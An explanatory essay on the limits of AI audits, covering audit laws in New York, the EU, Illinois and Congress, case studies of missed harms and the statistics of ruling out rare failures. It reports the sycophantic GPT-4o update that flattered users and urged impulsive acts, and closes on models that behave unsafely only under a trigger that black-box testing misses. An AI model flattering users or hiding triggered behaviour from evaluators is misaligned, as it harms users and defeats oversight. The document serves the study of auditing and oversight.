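# The limits of AI audits: opaque models, unforeseen effects and risks without numbers

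## What is an AI audit, and who must have one?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated claims or criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The practice is modelled on financial auditing, in which an outside firm checks a company's accounts every year and gives an opinion that investors can rely on without seeing the books. AI developers also keep much of what they know about their systems confidential, sometimes for good reasons, so the customers, insurers and governments who bear the consequences cannot check it for themselves. Legislators in the United States and Europe have responded with a patchwork of audit requirements, some in force since 2023 and others not due to begin until 2028.

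### The parts of an audit

An audit can examine a product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, or a model, the trained network that may underlie thousands of products. It can also examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased systems and how its managers decide what to release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. A thorough test of a chatbot does not show whether a thief could copy the model from the company's servers, or how staff are using a stronger, unreleased model.

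The criterion is what the auditor compares the object with, such as a statute, a technical standard, the company's published safety policy or a single claim in its marketing. The evidence depends on the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity, and may retrain it. With outside-the-box access, the auditor can examine documents, training data, code and internal test results, and talk to staff. One kind of access does not guarantee the others, so an auditor might read all of a company's safety memos without being able to query its model.

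An audit's conclusion should state its scope and indicate how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence, which they call "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the upper two levels not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons.

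A single audit is not enough because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. A conclusion that was accurate when the auditor signed it can become misleading within days or weeks. Recurring audits address this by repeating the assessment on a schedule or after set events, such as a new release.

An auditor who helped build a system, or who owns shares in the company that made it, isn't independent and has a reason to overlook faults. Audit rules commonly bar such ties but let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. Critics have objected to this arrangement too.

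News reports describe several things as audits that lack one or more of these parts. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks, with no judgement about whether it is good enough for any purpose. A safety evaluation tests for a particular danger, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. An auditor may use one as evidence, but a developer can also run one on its own model and keep the result private. An accredited body issues a certificate after an audit, usually for a fixed period, and the certificate is only as good as the audit and the criterion behind it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of American proposals, describes it as notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

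Checking a claim is different from searching for unknown risks. Suppose a company states that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with chemical weapons. An auditor then knows what to test, what would count against the claim and roughly when to stop. An auditor searching for unknown risks has no such guide, and finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Brundage and colleagues define frontier auditing as verifying companies' claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both the verification and the evaluation start from something already written down, although the proposal would let auditors widen their scope as issues emerge. Current and forthcoming laws also mostly call for checking claims.

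### New York City and the European Union

New York City has the narrowest of these duties and one of the oldest. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the previous year. The auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

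The auditor's task is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor computes a selection rate, the share of candidates in the group whom the tool advances, and then an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation doesn't cover age or disability. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but researchers who looked for these summaries found few. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a very low one still meets the audit requirement, though it may face claims under discrimination law.

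The EU's Digital Services Act is far broader. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks the whole service, including the algorithms that rank and recommend content, against a long chapter of legal duties and any codes of conduct the company has joined. The auditor has a right of access to data and premises. A firm cannot do the audit if it sold the company related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, and no firm may do it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to set out its response to the auditor's recommendations.

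One of the audited duties is a yearly assessment of "systemic risks", such as foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, elections or minors. The company writes the assessment, and the auditor judges whether it did so properly. The audit can expose a careless assessment, but an auditor who shares the company's view of the risks will have little to add.

The EU's AI Act has no general requirement for a yearly outside audit. For high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, Article 9 requires the provider to manage "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep reviewing them throughout the system's life. In most cases the provider checks its own compliance with the Act. Outside inspectors, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.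 If they assess a provider's quality management under the Act, they also audit it periodically afterwards. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. The law firm Cooley's commentary *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with California and New York laws as rules under which developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

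### American laws on frontier models

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this as a way for the state to gather evidence first, since premature rules may entrench bad policy but delay may leave society exposed. New York's amended RAISE Act and an Illinois act of July 2026 use the same core template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the Illinois act also requires an audit.

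Illinois requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the California and New York laws have no such requirement. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

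FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audits as checks on whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The framework must cover a set list of subjects, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's internal use of its models, but the developer writes it. A company that promises little may therefore have an easier audit than one that promises a lot.

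Other states have focused first on the auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 account by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two California measures. SB 813 provides for working groups to set standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license such auditors.

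A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of this. Representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day. Two months later, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse over AI legislation and President Trump as still opposed to it. The bill is not law, but its drafters separated two questions that other schemes combine.

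The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "large" developers to have a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own published framework. Large developers are those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. The auditor would have to show competence, with experience employing or contracting people who know about frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other.

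Only "very large" developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess on an ongoing basis whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines these as developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also distinguishes certifying compliance from vetting the ultimate adequacy of a company's safety practices.

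Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. Catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The department would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

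If the bill passed, it would also override the Illinois act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists that act, along with those of California and New York, among the state laws the bill's preemption clause is aimed at.

### The White House accord

The broadest American commitment so far is a voluntary two-page accord on the safety of frontier models, which President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company is to have: internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both.

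Press accounts differ on what the auditor is to assess. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and Mascellino report that the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls are working. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditor is to assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, which would be a much larger undertaking. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it.

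Dates followed on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a first board review by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the published commitments don't say how often the work must be repeated. Oddly, the auditors are to be hired a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably use to judge the controls.

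### Three limits

Each of these schemes depends on what an auditor can find out, which is limited in at least three ways. First, large models are hard to inspect, even for the people who train them. According to Duball, Trump made a similar point to reporters on the day of the signing, saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". An auditor with black-box access sees only how a model behaves on the inputs they try, and deeper access helps only as far as someone can interpret what it exposes.

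Audits also miss harms that nobody has thought of. The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both frame their duties around foreseeable risks, which is reasonable because no company can plan for an effect nobody has imagined. But if an effect isn't on the list of foreseeable risks, auditors will probably miss it too, no matter how many audits they do.

Other risks are easy to name, but nobody can responsibly quantify them before they occur. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to weigh the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe against benefits that have not arrived yet. Better access would clearly reduce the problem of opaque models, but it is much less clear how access, or any amount of testing, could help estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

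## What have audits of AI products found, and what have they missed?

Outside examiners have found serious faults in AI products, but many of the best-known discoveries came from researchers whose work was not required by law. Audits required by law have a weaker record so far. Most of the evidence on them concerns hiring tools and online platforms, because the audits of frontier developers under the Illinois act and the White House accord have not yet taken place.

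### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial software to help choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

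The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They tested whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick on average:

average illness of Black patients with score R = average illness of White patients with score R

Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

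The fault arose because the developer had trained the software to predict next year's medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and worse experiences with doctors. The software therefore understated how ill they were, even though it predicted spending accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found little wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that auditors should ask who chose a system's objective and why.

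The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. Changing only the prediction target would have raised the Black share less. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black if the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent Black if it predicted chronic conditions.

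The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The researchers could find this harm because it was a measurable gap in the software's outputs, and the hospital had records to compare them against. Diagnoses and laboratory results measured illness independently of the software's own target. The researchers also had the software's inputs, its outputs and a description of what it predicted, which outsiders rarely get, and they did the work without contacting the manufacturer. An earlier review by the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, but it judged their accuracy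 by how well they predicted cost, a measure that would hide the problem.

Face recognition had a similar history. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested vendors' systems, but *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that before 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups. An outside study called Gender Shades helped to change that. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. This gap was easy to measure once someone decided to, but repeating NIST's earlier tests would not have revealed it, because every round had the same systematic blind spot.

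### New York's bias audits

Researchers have had trouble finding the audits required by New York's hiring law, which should be good at detecting this kind of harm because auditors must look for gaps between groups every year. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants.

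Nobody can tell from this how many employers broke the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so one with no published audit might not use a covered tool, might believe its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators generally start to suspect discrimination. But an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. The published audits are therefore a poor sample, though this doesn't prove that employers systematically withhold bad ones.

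Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is higher than the earlier study's partly because it counts whole audits, each of which may contain many ratios, while the earlier study counted individual ratios.

The larger problem was missing data. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors had left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If s is the number of people selected from that group, n the number of its known applicants and x the number of applicants with missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between two bounds:

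s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and 25 other applicants do not state their sex. The reported impact ratio for women is 0.8. If all 25 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 32 to 52 percent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. On the same assumption, 70 percent of the ratios across the published audits could fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, 28 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8.

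Some audits could not have found bias. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores, which are unrelated to how the tool works. For scoring tools, the auditor checks who scores above the median, but an employer might interview only the top few percent, where the gap between groups could be quite different. Audits are meant to be repeated yearly, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

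An overall ratio can also hide gaps within the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5 percent of registered job seekers and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers followed candidates through each stage, they found five disparities. At the shortlisting stage for mid-salary jobs, for example, the impact ratio was 0.786, and there were salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. The researchers believe such mismatches are the norm in AI-assisted decisions. This is plausible, but an audit of one agency isn't enough to establish it.

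The city's checks on the audits were weaker still. The New York State Comptroller reviewed two years of enforcement, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city department responsible for the law had examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. Complaints were supposed to alert the department to other violations, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

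### The first Digital Services Act audits

The Digital Services Act gives auditors much more scope than New York does, and its audits report breaches. In the first round, published in late 2024, all 19 audited services except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A year later, 19 services received a negative opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat received a fully positive one.

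KPMG (2026), itself one of the main auditors, gives a more favorable account. It found that 79 percent of opinions in the second round were positive, up from 72 percent, and that negative ones fell from 11 percent to 6 percent. Both accounts can be right, because auditors reach a separate conclusion on each legal duty and a platform can meet most of its duties while failing one.

The auditors were most lenient on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which matter most here. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found mostly positive conclusions, with or without comments. Auditors generally checked that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They rarely asked whether the platform had found the right risks. For four services (AliExpress, Facebook,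 Instagram and TikTok), auditors declined to give a conclusion on these duties because the European Commission was already investigating them. They argued the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, traces much of the leniency to the audit criteria. For Facebook, the accounting firm EY used the text of the law as its criterion and, where the law was vague, added a definition from Facebook's owner, Meta. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation. This affected what the audit reported. The Act entitles users to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them, and campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of that feed, but EY's audit did not mention this as a problem. In its audit of YouTube,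 EY said it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits. Auditors had a legal right to the relevant data, so lack of access doesn't explain why they gave no opinion.

X, formerly Twitter, had a tougher auditor, FTI Consulting, which gave negative conclusions on systemic risk even though the Commission had an open investigation. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the document. X declined to carry out the recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so at least some of the fall in negative opinions reflects the lack of a conclusion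 rather than an improvement at X.

The Commission has been more positive than the critics. One of its officials told MLex, a regulatory news service, that auditors had carried out the first round "diligently", that it was largely a success, and that many companies were already correcting themselves. Even by the critics' account, the audits have made public some internal standards that outsiders had not seen, such as Facebook's rule that seven infringements in a year count as "frequent". But the audits are much better evidence of whether a platform has followed a procedure than of whether its algorithms cause harm.

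### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An audit does little good if nobody fixes the faults it finds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks for public evidence of fixes. It covers 449 reports on frontier models published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The paper classes 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

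They found no specific and proportionate response for 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. To count as a response, a company had to publicly document a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access, and attribute it to the finding. A company that fixed a fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as not having responded. Companies may therefore have acted on some of the 154, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has dealt with a risk. Governments have left little record of action either. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

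Most of the testing that developers cite is their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68 percent of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, were internal. Developers also partly fund some of the outside evaluators. Internal testing has advantages in access and speed, but it failed in at least one well-documented case.

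### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

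OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

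Before the release, OpenAI put the model through four kinds of check. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness produced good results. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused on malicious users, though they also covered answers on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, a comparison with the existing version, and they seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's managers released the model because of the good test results, despite the unease of a few testers, a decision the company has since called "the wrong call".

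OpenAI had foreseen this harm. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release.

Whether an outside auditor would have caught the sycophancy depends on the criterion. An audit of compliance with a framework for catastrophic risk, like the audits Illinois will require, would probably have passed the update, because such frameworks focus on dangers like cyberattacks and biological weapons. An auditor who used the Model Spec as the criterion would have been much more likely to catch the problem. They could have described a foolish plan to the old and new versions and compared the replies, which needs only black-box access. With outside-the-box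 access, they could also have seen that the list of tests included none for sycophancy and read the testers' doubts.

But OpenAI's managers knew about those doubts and released the model anyway. An auditor without the power to delay a release would only have given them one more opinion to weigh. A yearly audit could also have missed this update, because OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and withdrew this one within days. An outside auditor could have caught the problem, but only with a broad criterion and a place in the release process. Current audit laws don't provide for either.

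### What the failed checks had in common

Several of the checks that failed used the same measure as the product or company they were checking. The Society of Actuaries used cost to judge software trained to predict cost. OpenAI rewarded its model for pleasing users, then took users' approval as a reason to release it. EY assessed Facebook against Facebook's own definitions. The successful investigators used independent evidence, such as a laboratory result or a breakdown by group that nobody had asked for. They could also choose their own question, which an auditor hired to check compliance usually can't.

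Known cases make audits look better at finding problems than they are, because a harm that nobody finds leaves no record. An audit's detection power is the probability that it finds a given problem if the problem is present. Suppose auditors have caught eight of the ten known faults in some class of products, which suggests a detection power of 80 percent. If the products have another 30 faults that nobody has noticed, the true figure is 20 percent, and nobody could tell from the record. The record also omits faults that companies find and quietly fix before release, so it may understate the benefits of testing, but knowing about those fixes would not show how many faults remain.

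A second, independent check can find some of the problems the first one missed, as the Comptroller's did in New York, but only if the second checker knows to look for them. Before 2019, NIST's regular tests of face recognition provided no evidence of racial gaps because NIST had not measured them.

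## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Suppose an auditor knows which failure to look for, tests a model for it 10,000 times and never sees it. The failure could still happen many thousands of times a day in a popular AI product, because such products answer far more queries than any auditor tries. Statisticians and engineers worked out how little a clean test record proves long before chatbots. Researchers at AI companies have since found ways to learn more from each test, but these methods depend on assumptions that an auditor can't always check.

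### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of queries, it passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

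p ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because they have not yet had a disaster with it. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product that answers a billion queries a day would fail 300,000 times a day. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, so a billion is a realistic figure. An auditor would need 3 billion clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day in a billion queries.

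The same formula gives the tests' detection power, which is their chance of revealing at least one failure. For n tests and a failure rate of p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a model fails on one query in 100,000, an auditor who runs 10,000 tests has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it fail. If that model handled a billion queries a day, it would fail about 10,000 times.

The 300,000 figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, since a model that never fails would produce the same clean record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the likely rate. If closely related models have failed about once in a million queries, a company would be foolish to plan for 300,000 failures a day. But it would need good evidence that the new model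 resembles the old ones before relying on their failure rate.

Small groups of users need tests of their own. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 200 of an auditor's 10,000 tests imitate a teenager in distress, the upper limit on the failure rate for that group is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 percent. The tests must also be independent. An auditor who rewords each of 100 prompts 100 times has 10,000 results but may learn little more from them than from the original 100 prompts.

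### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers took over flight controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail in at most one of every billion ten-hour missions. Software that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the software meets the target would take about three times as long, even if no copy failed.

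Such targets are more reasonable than they look. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

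Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can gain confidence in the repair only by running the software for a long time again. Updates to AI models raise the same problem, because an auditor who counts old tests towards a new version assumes that the update did no harm.

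Engineers also hoped to combine several imperfect programs into one very reliable system. If two programs each fail once in a million inputs, and independently, they will fail together only once in a trillion. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Showing that simultaneous failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. The same problem arises when an AI company puts a filter on top of a model and multiplies the two failure rates.

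Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than they run in service. The expected testing time is:

testing time ≈ time per test × inputs per mission ÷ permitted probability of failure

A flight computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so a single mission contains 360,000 of them. A system that receives one input a day needs far fewer tests to cover the same period. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to see one failure at the target rate falls as follows:

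| Inputs in normal use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They did not expect this to help much, because slow systems usually take longer over each input, and someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

Littlewood and Strigini put the same difficulty in terms of what a reasonable person should believe. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer started with no opinion about its reliability. The observer should then give this probability that it will run for a further t hours:

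probability of no failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. By the same formula, a model that has passed 10,000 tests without failure has an even chance of answering the next 10,000 queries without failure. A product with a billion queries a day receives 10,000 in less than a second.

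An observer who starts with a more favourable opinion can reach a more favourable conclusion, but that opinion needs evidence too. A developer might offer its record as evidence. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and there was no other reason to trust it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11 ÷ 12, leaving a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. Even this estimate assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two programs are.

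### How much does cheap testing help?

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the argument they had made two decades earlier, but acknowledged that cheaper and faster computers had made very long tests on simulated hardware feasible. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, but they had not claimed one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is practical.

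AI models are even easier to test many times than aircraft software. A developer can run thousands of identical copies at once, and most chatbot queries take seconds. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests, which is as many queries as a product answering a billion a day handles in three days. Testing on this scale would be expensive, and few outside auditors could pay for it, but it could be done in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli's argument is therefore much weaker for chatbots, at least, than it was for aircraft. It is stronger for AI agents that work on one task for hours, because each test also takes hours.

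Running the tests is only part of the work. Littlewood and Strigini observed that as tests become cheaper, the main doubts shift to the equipment that runs them and the "oracle", the method of deciding whether each answer is correct. At one minute per answer, people would need about 25,000 working years to grade 3 billion answers. An auditor would therefore use another AI model as the grader, and any weakness in the grader weakens the result. If the grader recognises only a share s of failures, the upper limit after n apparently clean tests becomes:

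p ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n)

If a grader detects only half of all failures, the limit that testing can place on the failure rate doubles. Testing places no limit on a kind of failure that the grader never detects. A grader can also be too strict. One that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms in 3 billion tests, and somebody would have to tell them apart from real failures.

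The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for queries like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and they knew of no way to work out from tests in one setting how reliable a program would be in another. An engineer can test a bridge by loading it more heavily than traffic ever will, but software has no equivalent test, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that looks almost the same.

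Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used in testing and those in real use. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of query, which makes up one in 1,000 test inputs but one in ten queries from real users. The model will fail 100 times as often in use as in the test. Running more tests with the same mix of inputs would make the estimate of the test failure rate more precise, but it wouldn't bring that estimate closer to the failure rate in use.

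### Conditions that are rare in testing and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong an auditor can be about a model that behaves unsafely under a certain condition, called a trigger, but otherwise gives the same answers as a safe model. For example, developers might test a self-driving car on few snowy roads and then sell it to someone who lives where it always snows.

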